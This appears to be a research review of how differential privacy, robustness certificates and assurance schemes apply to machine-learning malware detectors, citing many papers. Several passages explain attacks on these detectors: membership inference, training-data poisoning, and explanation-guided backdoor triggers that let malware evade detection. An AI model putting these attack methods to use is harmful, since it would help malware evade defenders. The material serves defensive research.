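A neural network learns by adjusting its weights in small steps. Each step uses a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how changing each weight would affect the error. DP-SGD works as follows:

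1. Pick a random batch of records and compute a separate gradient g for each one.
2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is its length.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.
5. Add the step's privacy cost to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

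Suppose a network has two weights, the clipping limit C is 1, and a batch contains two files. File A's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). File B's gradient is (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The sum is (0.9, 0.4). Without file A it would be (0.3, −0.4), so A moves the sum by a distance of 1 instead of the 5 it would have without clipping. With σ = 1, the noise typically moves each number in the sum by a similar amount, so someone who sees only the noisy sum can't be confident that A was in the batch.

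*Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026) gives the privacy loss of a whole training run as roughly proportional to qε√T, where q is the share of all records in each batch, ε is the privacy loss from one step for the records in its batch, and T is the number of steps. Doubling the number of passes through the data therefore multiplies the total privacy loss by about 1.4. Private training is easier with a large dataset, because ten times as many records, with the same batch size and number of passes, cut the total loss to about a third.

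The developer also has to tune C and σ carefully, according to *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025). If C is too low, clipping discards much of what the network could learn from the files, but raising C also increases the noise. Trial runs on private records should count towards the privacy budget too.

As a rough guide, *Assessing the Impact of Image Dataset Features on Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2024) cites advice that an ε of up to 1 is strong and up to 10 is reasonable, while anything higher gives a weak formal guarantee or none. Strong guarantees can greatly reduce accuracy. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports that DP-SGD reaches only 56.4% accuracy at ε = 1 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The paper's own method reaches 82.96%, but it protects only the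 images, not their labels.

### Retraining on EMBER every two weeks

Malware changes, so a vendor has to keep retraining, and each training run on the same records uses more of the privacy budget. If a vendor retrains every two weeks for a year on everything it has collected, at ε = 1 each time, a file from the first batch takes part in 26 runs. The ε values add up to 26, which would allow that file's inclusion to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to about 200 billion.

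Gondara, Wang and Carvalho (2022), in *Differentially Private Ensemble Classifiers for Data Streams*, avoid this by using each file to train only one network. They divided EMBER's programs from 2018 into two-week chunks, averaging about 33,000 programs each, and trained a separate network on each chunk with DP-SGD. The detector is a weighted vote of the five latest networks. Because each file influences only one network, the total privacy loss stays at ε = 1 however many networks the vendor releases.

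The weights in the vote also depend on private files, because they reflect how well each network does on recent programs. Gondara and colleagues set aside 20% of each chunk, never train on it, and use it to weight five networks, with a privacy loss of ε/5 for each. Each file is used for either training or weighting, so the overall privacy loss is the larger of the two losses, not their sum. At ε = 1, the noise in the weights typically changes a network's average squared error by less than 0.001, so nearly all the loss of accuracy must come from training.

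Compared with the same ensemble without privacy, the loss averaged less than 3% at ε = 1 and about 9% at ε = 0.2. These averages cover a synthetic dataset, a set of house prices and two versions of EMBER, one with equal numbers of malicious and benign programs and one with 30% malicious, so the loss on EMBER alone could be higher or lower.

The small loss depends on pre-training. Gondara and colleagues trained a network without noise on EMBER's programs from the first half of 2017, which they treated as public, then used DP-SGD to retrain only its last two layers on each chunk. Pre-training improved the private detector by more than 10% on average on both versions of EMBER. It did not help the non-private detector, so a vendor with no public data would probably lose more than 10% from private training.

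The size of the network explains much of this. The full network has about 8.6 million weights, and DP-SGD adds noise to every one. With σ = 1, the noise added in one step has a length of about 2,900C, while the sum of the clipped gradients from a 100-file batch has a length of at most 100C. Retraining only the last two layers, which have about 276,000 weights, reduces the noise to about 525C. Training can still succeed because the noise points in a different random direction at each step and partly cancels out.

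A vendor might not get the same benefit, because the "public" programs came from the same collection as the private ones, while a customer's in-house software may look unlike anything public. Gondara and colleagues measured accuracy and balanced accuracy, which do not show how much malware the detector would catch at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and a loss of 3% could matter a great deal at that rate.

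The privacy guarantee also has two weaknesses. First, its δ is 0.0001, but each network trains on only about 23,000 programs, and the usual advice for a dataset that size is to keep δ below about 0.00004. Second, the proof treats samples as independent. If a company submits a new build of the same program every two weeks, its builds influence 26 networks in a year, and the guarantee for the program as a whole weakens to ε = 26.

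Near-copies within a chunk cause a similar problem. *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) found that many distinct Android apps have identical or nearly identical features. Hiding one of 50 near-copies does little to hide what they have in common. Near-copies can also inflate accuracy when they appear in both the training and test data, which could make private training seem to reduce accuracy less than it does.

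### Android results and what their ε covers

In *AI-powered malware detection with Differential Privacy for zero trust security*, Nawshin, Unal and colleagues (2024) report a much smaller loss at even lower values of ε. They trained one small network on 19 static features of about 30,000 Android apps, and another on 33 features recorded while about 11,600 apps ran. They compared the small networks with larger ones, including CapsNet and LSTM, and tested whether the small networks could also identify a malicious app's category.

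| Task and network | No noise | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, static, small network | 99.72% | 97.78% | 97.84% | 99.21% |
| Detection, static, CapsNet | 94.77% | 78.65% | 81.27% | 86.22% |
| Detection, behaviour, small network | 95.77% | 93.49% | 94.43% | 94.36% |
| Detection, behaviour, LSTM | 92.32% | 82.37% | 84.69% | 89.74% |
| Naming the category, static, small network | 93.33% | 85.72% | 92.09% | 92.73% |
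| Naming the category, behaviour, small network | 94.24% | 79.5% | 89.54% | 91.59% |

Private training lowers the small network's detection accuracy by at most about 2 points. Identifying the malware category is harder, and at ε = 0.1 the loss is 8 points with static features and 15 with behavioural features. About 85% of the apps in the behaviour dataset are malicious, so a detector that flagged every app would be more accurate than the LSTM, which reaches 82.37%.

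These values of ε do not cover the privacy of the whole training process. Like DP-SGD, the published algorithm adds noise to the summed gradient, but it clips each app's features instead of its gradient. The paper's text describes gradient clipping, so the code may differ from the printed algorithm. The printed algorithm does not limit how far one app can move the sum, so the noise may be too small to hide that app's contribution.

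The algorithm also uses the full ε in each of 30 rounds without adding up the privacy loss. Even with correct clipping, the total loss over 30 rounds of Gaussian noise would be about √30, or 5.5, times that of one round, so the stated ε of 0.1 would become roughly 0.55, and 1.0 would become roughly 5.5. Nawshin and colleagues also chose the features and balanced the training data using the original records, with no noise. The experiment shows that a small network can tolerate some noise, but it does not establish a detection accuracy of 97.78% at ε = 0.1.

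In *Differential Privacy Preservation for Graph-based Federated Learning under Malware Attacks*, Amjath and Henna found a much larger loss of accuracy with 2,500 Android apps. Their network classifies each app from a graph of which functions call which others. Accuracy was 90.04% without privacy, 70.44% at ε = 5, 80% at ε = 12 and 92.22% at ε = 20. The gain at ε = 20 is about 11 of the 500 test apps. Amjath and Henna suggest that the noise may have helped by reducing overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data.

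They recommend an ε between 12 and 18, which is too high for a meaningful formal privacy guarantee. Four fifths of their apps are malicious, so a detector that flagged every app would be about 80% accurate, the same as theirs at ε = 12. Their dataset is also small, which makes private training harder. As printed, their algorithm clips the average gradient rather than each app's gradient, so the usual DP-SGD privacy accounting may not apply here either.

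### Rare malware families

Private training probably hurts detection of rare malware families most. A family with thousands of files can produce a combined gradient large enough to stand out from the noise DP-SGD adds, but three files are too few. Clipping makes this worse because it shrinks large gradients, which unfamiliar files often have.

Differential privacy limits how much a detector can learn from a few files. Suppose a detector trained without any files from a certain malware family has a 5% chance of catching a file from that family. Ignoring δ, adding one of the family's files to the training set at ε = 0.2 can raise that chance to at most 6.1%, and adding ten to at most 37%. With 100 files the limit disappears. At ε = 1, one file can raise the chance to at most 13.6%. The limit matters less if the family resembles other malware that the detector already catches.

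Dividing the data into chunks could add to the problem. If 30 files from a new family arrive over six weeks, each network trains on only about ten of them, just when a vendor most needs to learn the family quickly.

Nawshin and colleagues' results fit this expectation but do not test it properly. In their behaviour dataset, adware is the smallest malicious category, with 1,253 apps. The share of adware identified correctly fell from 92% without noise to between 70% and 77% with it. For SMS malware, the largest category with 3,904 apps, the share fell only from 98% to between 95% and 97%. But a category with more than 1,000 apps is not very rare, and the researchers added synthetic examples to balance the categories. In their static dataset, where the categories are almost equal in size, adware still lost 8 points at ε = 0.2 and ransomware lost 2, so size can't be the only cause.

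### How serious is membership inference?

How well membership inference works in practice partly determines how much accuracy is worth giving up for differential privacy. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) describes a simple attack that guesses a file was in the training data if the model's error on it is low. The attacker can also use the model's confidence or its internal representation of the file, as *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2025) explains for models that look for security flaws in code.

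*Membership Inference Via Backdooring In Image-Based Malware Classification* tests a membership attack on malware detectors. The attacker adds a pattern to some malicious files and gets them into the training data labelled as benign. If the detector then treats files with the pattern differently, the attacker concludes that the detector was trained on the altered files. The attack worked on five networks when 1% of the training data carried the pattern.

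This is also a poisoning attack, so it does not measure how much a detector leaks about ordinary files. For the original EMBER, 1% would be 6,000 labelled training files, a group too large for single-record differential privacy to hide. Gondara, Nawshin, Amjath and their co-authors do not report testing their private detectors with a membership attack.

In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue that these attacks are a weak threat in practice and do not justify the accuracy lost to differential privacy. They reviewed 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Of the 37 target models they could check, 27 were at least 10 points more accurate on their training data than on new data, which makes it easier to tell whether an example was used in training. Of 50 models, 38 were well below the best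 accuracy available. The attack's results were reliable in only 16 of the 61 combinations, and no attack was reliable, computationally practical and successful against a realistic model.

The reliability of a membership inference attack depends heavily on what share of the tested records were in the training data. LiRA, a strong attack from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, identified 4.1% of the training records in a shopping dataset while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. At these rates, if half the tested records are training records, 97.6% of the records it flags are correctly identified. That falls to 82% if a tenth are training records, and to 4% if one in a thousand are.

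Even when the average risk is low, a few records can be at serious risk. On CIFAR-10, LiRA identified only 2.2% of the training images, but almost all its positive answers were correct, even when only a tenth of the tested images were training images. If a company's confidential program is among the few exposed records, the safety of the others doesn't help the company. Many researchers therefore judge an attack by how many records it can identify with very few false alarms.

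Differential privacy limits this kind of confident identification. If a tenth of the tested records are training records, then, ignoring δ, no attack at ε = 1 can be right about more than about 23% of the records it identifies as training records. At ε = 8 the limit is 99.7%, which is almost no protection.

None of the datasets in Jebreel and colleagues' review contains malware. LiRA requires training between 32 and 256 additional models, which they consider impractical in most settings, but an attacker could probably train that many copies of a small detector that uses extracted features. They also argue that knowing a person's record was in the training data usually doesn't let an attacker deduce that person's private attributes. A malware author, however, may find it useful just to know that a file was in the training data, though a near-copy there could be mistaken for the file itself.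 For a detector trained only on public malware, a 9% loss of accuracy seems hard to justify. The case for private training is stronger for customers' own files, but the available tests do not show how exposed those files are.

### Collecting less data

A vendor can also reduce the risk by never receiving the sensitive data. Ji and colleagues at Amazon convert each session of commands into lists of numbers on the customer's machine and add noise before sending them. The vendor's detector uses these noisy numbers to find unusual sessions, without access to the original text. The noise protects the commands customers send, including those the vendor inspects but does not train on.

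The paper's privacy settings are too weak to guarantee much privacy. The detector's AUC is 0.99 at ε = 0.95 and δ = 1, but any system satisfies differential privacy when δ is 1. At the strictest setting, ε = 0.75 and δ = 0.5, AUC falls to 0.90. By the paper's formula, lowering δ from 0.5 to 0.00001 would take about 3.6 times as much noise, and the paper does not report how well the detector would work with that much.

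Massidda and colleagues add no noise. Their Android detector extracts permissions, function calls and web addresses in the code from each app file. They trained it on 38,992 apps from 2024 and the first half of 2025, chose its settings using later apps, and tested it on 4,760 apps from the last quarter of 2025. At its original threshold, the detector caught 66% of the malware, and 93% of its alarms were correct. At a lower threshold, it caught 84% of the malware, but the share of correct alarms fell to 85%.

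They then let the detector send apps it was uncertain about to a sandbox. On the apps it did classify, it caught 87% of the malware, and 88% of its alarms were correct. These figures exclude the 6.7% of apps it was uncertain about, on which the sandbox performed badly. They submitted 50 malicious and 50 benign apps from this group. Running automatically, the sandbox labelled only 7 of the malicious apps and 22 of the benign ones as malicious. When a person used the apps in the sandbox, it labelled 27 of the malicious apps and 20 of the benign ones as malicious.

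Massidda and colleagues suggest that, thanks to recent work, choosing a sandbox for privacy no longer has to reduce detection, but their results do not support this for difficult apps. They did not run the same apps through a detector that uses data from real phones, so it remains unknown how much doing without that data reduces detection. The sandbox also belongs to an outside company, ANY.RUN. Sending an app there reveals nothing about the phone's owner, but a company that submits its unreleased software still discloses that software to a third party.

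## Combining private training with robustness certificates

A vendor that wants both privacy and robustness guarantees can train a detector with DP-SGD and then certify its verdicts. The two methods are mathematically compatible, and researchers have combined them in image classifiers. No one appears to have trained a malware detector privately and also measured its certified accuracy against evasion, so most of the evidence below comes from image classification.

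### The privacy inequality applied to inputs

PixelDP (Lecuyer and colleagues, 2019) applies the inequality that defines differential privacy to the image a model classifies, rather than to the model's training set. It treats the image as the database and the image's features as the records (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2023, *XRAND*).

The classifier adds random noise to its input. Let p(x) be the average score that it gives a class over many noisy copies of x. With enough noise, every x′ within distance μ of x satisfies

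p(x) ≤ e^ε · p(x′) + δ,

and the same holds with x and x′ exchanged. Suppose there are two classes, δ is zero, and the average scores are 0.9 for "malicious" and 0.1 for "benign". An attacker who stays within distance μ can raise the benign score to at most 0.1 · e^ε. This is below one half whenever ε is less than about 1.61, so the verdict can't change.

PixelDP's own test also works with more than two classes. It requires the winning score to exceed e^(2ε) times the runner-up's score, plus (1 + e^ε)δ. This test is stricter because it lets the attacker lower the winner's score and raise the runner-up's as if the two were unrelated. In the example, ε would have to be below 1.10.

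For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, PixelDP certifies a radius of μ = σε / √(2 ln(1.25/δ)), which is valid for ε up to 1. With σ = 0.5 and a winning share of 0.99, the largest radius it can certify is about 0.28. Cohen and colleagues' formula gives 1.16 for the same votes because their proof uses the exact distribution of Gaussian noise, which a single pair of ε and δ describes only roughly.

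PixelDP does not protect training records, because its guarantee covers changes to one input while the training set stays fixed, whereas DP-SGD's covers changes to one record in the training set. For example, a detector could store every training file and give each noisy copy of an input the label of the nearest stored file. Its smoothed verdicts can have valid certificates, because the theorem allows any base classifier, but anyone who obtains the detector also obtains all the training files.

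Private training doesn't provide a robustness certificate either, since the detector could still change its verdict when an attacker edits a single byte.

### Training on noisy copies

Smoothing needs a base classifier trained on noisy copies of the training files. This conflicts with DP-SGD, which has to hide each record's full contribution. If training uses a file and three noisy copies, and clips each of the four gradients to length C, removing the file could change the gradient sum by up to 4C instead of C, so hiding it would take four times as much noise.

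Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023), in *Augment then Smooth*, solve this by averaging before clipping. If g₀ is the gradient for the original record and g₁ to g_K are the gradients for its K copies, the record contributes

clip_C( (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_K) / (K + 1) ).

Each training example's contribution has a length of at most C, however many copies of the example there are, so the privacy calculation is the same as for ordinary DP-SGD. Smoothing the trained model's verdicts doesn't use any more of the privacy budget, because further computation on a differentially private result can't weaken the guarantee.

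Wu and colleagues tested this on three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10). All the private networks had ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001. At that ε, one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to about 20. The results below use noise of σ = 0.25, and the average radius counts a misclassified image as zero.

| Images | Training | Clean accuracy, no smoothing | Average certified radius | Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 |
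|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.581 | 83.6% |
| MNIST | DP-SGD | 98.1% | 0.606 | 88.3% |
| MNIST | DP-SGD with noisy copies | 98.1% | 0.735 | 95.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.3% | 0.359 | 55.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | DP-SGD | 85.9% | 0.343 | 53.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | DP-SGD with noisy copies | 84.8% | 0.545 | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.055 | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | DP-SGD | 89.7% | 0.023 | 3.3% |
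| CIFAR-10 | DP-SGD with noisy copies | 87.6% | 0.246 | 41.8% |

On CIFAR-10, adding noisy copies raised certified accuracy from 3.3% to 41.8% and lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points. On MNIST, increasing the noise to σ = 1 raised the average radius to 1.262 but lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.25 to 85.6%.

The table doesn't show how much private training reduces certified accuracy, because Wu and colleagues did not include a non-private network trained on noisy copies. The clean accuracy figures are for the network alone, and the smoothed classifier may be less accurate. The CIFAR-10 network was also pre-trained on a large public image collection before private training. Such pre-training greatly helped Gondara and colleagues' private malware detector, and it probably helped here too.

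The number of copies made little difference. Certified accuracy was about the same when Wu and colleagues replaced each original image with a single noisy copy. Copies designed to fool the network worked no better than random ones and took longer to make.

DP-SGD could be practical with Huang and colleagues' deletion certificate if a developer gave it one shortened copy of each file per step, so that each file contributed a single clipped gradient. Accuracy might still suffer badly, because the noise in DP-SGD would make the patterns in the few remaining bytes harder to learn.

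### How each defence can weaken the other

Training a model to resist evasion can make its training records easier to identify. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, cites tests by Song and colleagues in which six defences against evasion all made membership inference more successful. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, suggest that adversarial training makes training records easier to recognise because the model fits them more closely. With DP-SGD, the formal privacy limit still holds if the developer averages and clips the gradients as Wu and colleagues do.

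Private training can also weaken robustness. Boenisch and colleagues altered images of digits with the Boundary Attack, which needs only the network's predicted labels. The attack succeeded on 19.1% of images against an ordinary network and 95.3% against a private one. The 95.3% is an extreme case, from a network whose settings they chose to illustrate a problem with gradients. Cresswell cites this work but reports that DP-SGD raised the success of membership inference from 19% to 95%. The figures measure evasion, and Boenisch and colleagues did not test membership inference.

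The broader results depend heavily on the clipping limit C. The table shows how often the Boundary Attack succeeded against two network designs with changes of Euclidean length 1.

| Training | Custom network | LeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 27.5% |
| DP-SGD, σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 21.6% | 38.5% |
| DP-SGD, σ = 1.3, C = 3 | 26.6% | 41.3% |
| DP-SGD, σ = 1.3, C = 5 | 51.3% | 49.7% |
| DP-SGD, σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 86.9% | 57.2% |

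All the private networks in this table have the same privacy guarantee, because DP-SGD scales its noise to C and the guarantee depends on σ, not C. But Boenisch and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, so a larger C made each update noisier. Much of the lost robustness therefore seems to come from poor training settings rather than from privacy. With C = 1 and changes of size 2, the attack succeeded less often against the private custom network (70.9%) than against the ordinary one (83.2%). On MNIST, Wu and colleagues also found that DP-SGD alone had a higher certified accuracy than ordinary training, so private training doesn't always hurt robustness.

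Some private networks appeared robust because their gradients gave the attack little useful information, a problem called gradient masking. An attack that follows the gradients never reached 100% success on custom networks with C = 10 and σ = 2 or 3, however many steps it took. Many of these networks' gradients were zero and others were very large. The Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, succeeded against the same networks on 98.3% and 93.6% of images. Tests of a private malware detector should therefore include attacks that use only its scores or verdicts. A certificate avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on any particular attack.

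Wu and colleagues found that DP-SGD left some images with very large gradients, which may make them easy to attack. They suggest clipping is the cause. Rare malware families, which private training probably hurts most, could therefore also be easier to disguise.

Private training and smoothing at the time of use act at different stages, but this alone is poor evidence that they combine safely. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) used eight pairs of defences from earlier work to test the rule that defences acting at different stages are compatible. The rule's predictions had a balanced accuracy of only 40%. The paper's own rule also considers whether the later defence undoes the earlier one, and it reached 90%. Smoothing doesn't undo private training, because it leaves the trained weights unchanged.

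### Reconstructing faces from a trained model

Like membership inference, model inversion reveals information about a model's training data. It reconstructs what a class in that data looks like. In face recognition, each class is a person, so a successful attack produces a recognisable face.

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, found that defences against attacks that reconstruct training images make networks easier to fool. With one defence, TL-DMI, a separate classifier matched 19% of reconstructed faces to the right person, down from 88%. But when an attacker could change each pixel by about an eighth of one brightness level out of 255, the network's accuracy fell from 90% to zero.

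Torp and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results for three defences. In that model, each percentage point of reduced leakage corresponds to a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points in accuracy under attack, depending on how large a change the attacker can make. They also trained networks to rely on patterns that people can't see and that tiny changes can disrupt. This cut successful reconstruction from 84% to 6.5%, which suggests that relying on these patterns is a cause of the protection and not just a side effect.

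Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) show in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that several other defences seemed to avoid this tradeoff partly because the attacks used to test them were too weak. They changed the function that the attack optimises and raised its learning rate tenfold. Against a defence called NegLS, successful reconstruction rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. Across all the networks they tested on one set of faces, measured leakage rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. With the stronger attacks and a second classifier to judge the faces, the earlier statistical model fitted the wider set of defences much better, though still not as well as it had fitted the original three.

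These findings may matter little for a detector that only separates malicious files from benign ones, since a reconstruction of a typical malicious file would reveal little about any particular file. They could matter more for a detector that identifies malware families, because a small family may contain only a few files. The original comparison did not include DP-SGD among its defences, so the results don't show how formal privacy guarantees affect robustness.

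### Using a certificate to hide an input

A robustness certificate can itself limit what a verdict reveals about the input. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that every input within the certified radius gets the same verdict. So someone who sees only the verdict can't tell which of those inputs produced it.

Suppose an observer tries to guess whether a verdict came from an input x or from a particular neighbour within the radius, with both equally likely. If the certificate is correct, the verdicts are identical and the observer is right half the time. If the certificate fails, which happens with probability at most α, the observer might always be right. The overall chance of a correct guess is at most

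(1 − α) · ½ + α = ½ + α/2.

With α = 0.01, that is 50.5%.

In malware detection, a deletion certificate of 134 bytes would mean that replacing a 16-byte password stored in a program with any other 16 bytes leaves the verdict unchanged. This protects the password only from someone who sees the verdict but not the file, since a vendor that receives the program can read the password directly.

The 50.5% limit holds for the exact majority vote, but a vote over sampled copies can return either verdict near the edge of the radius. If x always gets the verdict "malicious" and its neighbour gets it half the time, an observer can guess correctly 75% of the time. The margin that Cohen and colleagues suggest would bring the observer's chance of guessing correctly back down.

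Jin and colleagues tested the idea on a classifier that labels patients as high-risk. The attacker knows everything about a patient except age, sees a high-risk label, and works out which ages up to 60 would produce it. The median range was 23.5 years without smoothing and 30.0 years with the strongest smoothing. Accuracy fell from 100% to 84.2%, which is a large loss for widening the range by 6.5 years.

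The results were better against a model inversion attack that sees only the labels a face classifier returns. Smoothing cut the attack's success from 73% to 21% while keeping accuracy at 98.4%. The most accurate network trained with DP-SGD had 97.3% accuracy and 44% attack success, and lowering attack success to 17% reduced accuracy to 61.7%. But the DP-SGD networks had ε values from about 3 million to 115 million, which are too high for a meaningful privacy guarantee, so the experiment doesn't compare smoothing with private training at a useful ε.

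Jin and colleagues found that a defence against evasion reduces inversion, while Torp and colleagues found that robust networks leak more. The results probably differ because Torp and colleagues' attacker has the network's weights, whereas Jin and colleagues' attacker sees only labels, which smoothing makes less sensitive to small changes in the input. An antivirus product that runs on customers' computers gives attackers a copy of the weights, so smoothing would not provide the same protection.

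Smoothing also does little to stop an attacker from training a copy of the model on its outputs. In Jin and colleagues' test, the copy's accuracy fell mainly when the original model's did.

### Limiting the effect of poisoned training files

Private training can help against poisoning, in which an attacker places chosen files in the training data. Suppose training satisfies pure ε-differential privacy, with δ = 0, and has a 0.99 chance of producing a detector that classifies a certain file correctly. The chance of a wrong verdict is 0.01, and each poisoned record can multiply it by at most e^ε. After k poisoned records, the correct verdict is still the more likely one as long as

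e^(kε) × 0.01 < 0.5.

At ε = 1, the left side is 0.20 for three records and 0.55 for four, so training tolerates three. It tolerates 19 at ε = 0.2 and none at ε = 8. DP-SGD also has a parameter δ, but with δ = 0.00001 the limits are still 3 at ε = 1 and 19 at ε = 0.2.

These numbers are tiny for a malware dataset, since even 1% of EMBER's labelled training files would be 6,000. Lowering ε to 0.2 also reduced accuracy by about 9% on average in Gondara and colleagues' tests.

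The guarantee applies to the probability over many training runs, but a vendor may train only one detector. At ε = 1, three poisoned files could raise the chance that this detector misclassifies the file from 1% to 20%. A majority vote over many separately trained detectors would reduce this risk. But if the vendor trained them all on the same records and released them, their privacy losses would add up.

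A backdoor attack combines poisoning with evasion. The attacker plants training files that contain a trigger, such as an unusual combination of features, and later adds the trigger to malware. A certificate against this attack has to jointly cover changes to the training data and to the file being classified. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) provides one by treating noisy training and noisy classification as two steps of a single random procedure.

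The method describes each step by a privacy profile, which gives the smallest possible δ for every ε. A profile loses much less information than the single (ε, δ) pair that made PixelDP's radius so small. Software then combines the profiles and calculates how far the two kinds of change together could shift the vote.

The paper applies this to DP-SGD and to Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote. Adding or removing one record affects only one part, so R such changes can affect at most R models.

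The same reasoning can be applied to byte deletion, although the paper does not do so. Suppose a vendor trains 100 detectors on separate parts of its data, deletes each byte of a file with probability 0.995, and finds that 99% of all votes are correct. If an attacker poisons R records and substitutes r bytes in the file, the correct share of the vote is at least

(1 − R/100) · 0.995^r − 0.01.

The first factor removes the votes of every detector that the attacker could have poisoned. The second factor keeps only the copies from which all the altered bytes have been removed. The last term accounts for the votes that were wrong to begin with. The verdict holds as long as the total is at least one half.

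| Poisoned training records | Certified radius (bytes) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 134 |
| 10 | 113 |
| 20 | 89 |
| 40 | 32 |

Ten poisoned records would reduce the radius by only 21 bytes. The assumption that 99% of votes are correct is probably optimistic, because each detector would be trained on 6,000 of EMBER's 600,000 labelled files. Partitioning also provides almost no privacy, because each record still has its full influence on one detector, which could memorise it. DP-SGD is the better choice for a vendor that also needs to protect its training records.

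The paper's experiments train models on MNIST and CIFAR-10 using DP-SGD, with up to ten passes through the training data. Certifying DP-SGD requires training many models to estimate how often they give the right answer, which would be expensive for a vendor that retrains often. The paper also corrects an earlier certificate for DP-SGD, which did not fully account for how the attacker's influence grows with the number of poisoned records.

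### Private explanations on EMBER, Contagio and Drebin

Nguyen and colleagues tested a form of differential privacy on malware detectors, but their method, XRand, protects explanations rather than training records. It is for cloud services that return each verdict with an explanation of how much each feature contributed.

Severi and colleagues showed in 2021 how an attacker can exploit such explanations. The attacker submits many files and adds up the explanations to find the features that most strongly suggest a file is harmless. The attacker then adds those features, as a trigger, to harmless files and submits them to a service that trains on its users' uploads. The retrained detector learns to associate the trigger with harmless files, so malware that contains it can evade detection.

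XRand hides which features matter most. It randomly swaps some of the top-ranked features with features from the next 50 ranks, favouring swaps that distort the explanation least. A smaller ε means more swaps. XRand then adjusts each file's explanation to match the new order.

When 1% of the training files carried the trigger, the attack succeeded on 77.8% of malware against a tree-based EMBER detector. XRand reduced this to 10.2% at ε = 1. Against a neural network trained on EMBER, the attack succeeded on 5.3% of malware with XRand at ε = 10. Nguyen and colleagues also tested XRand at ε = 10 on Contagio, a set of 10,000 PDFs, where the attack succeeded on 9.6% of malware, and on Drebin, a set of about 129,000 Android apps, where it succeeded on 7%. The explanations remained about as good as the originals at identifying the features that determined each verdict.

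XRand changes only the explanations, so it does not stop the detector from revealing its training records. It also works only if the attacker depends on those explanations. An attacker could instead train a similar detector on public EMBER files and compute explanations from that. A vendor could also avoid the problem XRand addresses by not returning explanations.

Nguyen and colleagues also report certified accuracies of about 90% against triggers added to a file at classification time. They base this certificate on PixelDP, but set the noise level using the average change XRand makes to the explanations. PixelDP needs a worst-case limit on how far an attacker's change to the input can move the value that receives the noise. An average change in explanations does not provide that limit, so the 90% figure does not establish robustness to evasion.

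## An assurance scheme that tests all three properties

*Certifying Accuracy, Privacy, and Robustness of ML-Based Malware Detection* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2024) assesses three malware detectors for all three properties, using tests and inspections instead of proofs. Only the researchers' own detector earned all three certificates. The study combines two earlier projects: a detector that needs few permissions and a general scheme for certifying machine-learning systems (Bena, *New Paper Accepted*, 2024).

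### A detector that reads six system totals

Many behaviour-based detectors record system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. This usually requires high-level permissions, which give the detector's maker extensive control over the computer. *Lightweight Behavior-Based Malware Detection* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2024) instead uses six measurements that need no such permissions: processor use, memory use, bytes read from and written to disk, and bytes received and sent over the network. Each is a total for the whole computer.

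The detector takes a reading every six seconds for one minute, and each recording contains 60 numbers in total. The researchers chose one minute after comparing several durations, because a shorter recording contains less information and a longer one gives the malware more time to act. The detector uses all 60 numbers directly. The researchers compressed some recordings to two dimensions only to plot them.

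The model is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes the readings in order and retains information from earlier ones, so it can detect patterns over time, such as heavy disk reading followed by heavy writing. The network is tiny, with 1,673 parameters, and took about 40 minutes to train.

Because the detector monitors only totals across all running programs, it can detect that a computer seems infected but not which program is responsible. The malware also runs for a minute before the first verdict, a delay that static detectors avoid and that may be long enough for ransomware to encrypt some files.

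### The evidence for 99.75% accuracy

Anisetti and colleagues ran about 5,000 malicious programs from VirusShare and common software, including Firefox, Spotify and WinRAR, on a Windows 7 virtual machine. They turned off its security features, gave the malware administrator rights and simulated the internet. They restored the machine to a clean state before each of the 10,000 runs.

The researchers considered 10,000 recordings too few for training, so they generated 100,000 synthetic ones with generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains one network to produce artificial samples and another to tell them from real ones. They used separate GANs for malicious and benign recordings, merged the synthetic and real data, and then split the result into training, validation and test sets.

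In a test on 21,624 recordings, the detector caught 99.73% of the malicious ones and had an overall accuracy of 99.75%. Anisetti and colleagues originally reported 85.66% accuracy and 10 false alarms, but both figures appear to be errors. With 25 false alarms, the counts add up to the size of the test set and match both the reported precision and the later accuracy figure of 99.75%.

If the split was random, about nine in ten test recordings were synthetic. Even if all 54 errors were on real recordings, the detector would have classified about 97% of those correctly. A more serious problem is that the GANs had learned from all the real recordings, including those in the test set. Some synthetic training recordings may therefore closely resemble real test recordings. The researchers could have avoided this by setting aside real recordings before training the GANs and testing the detector only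 on those.

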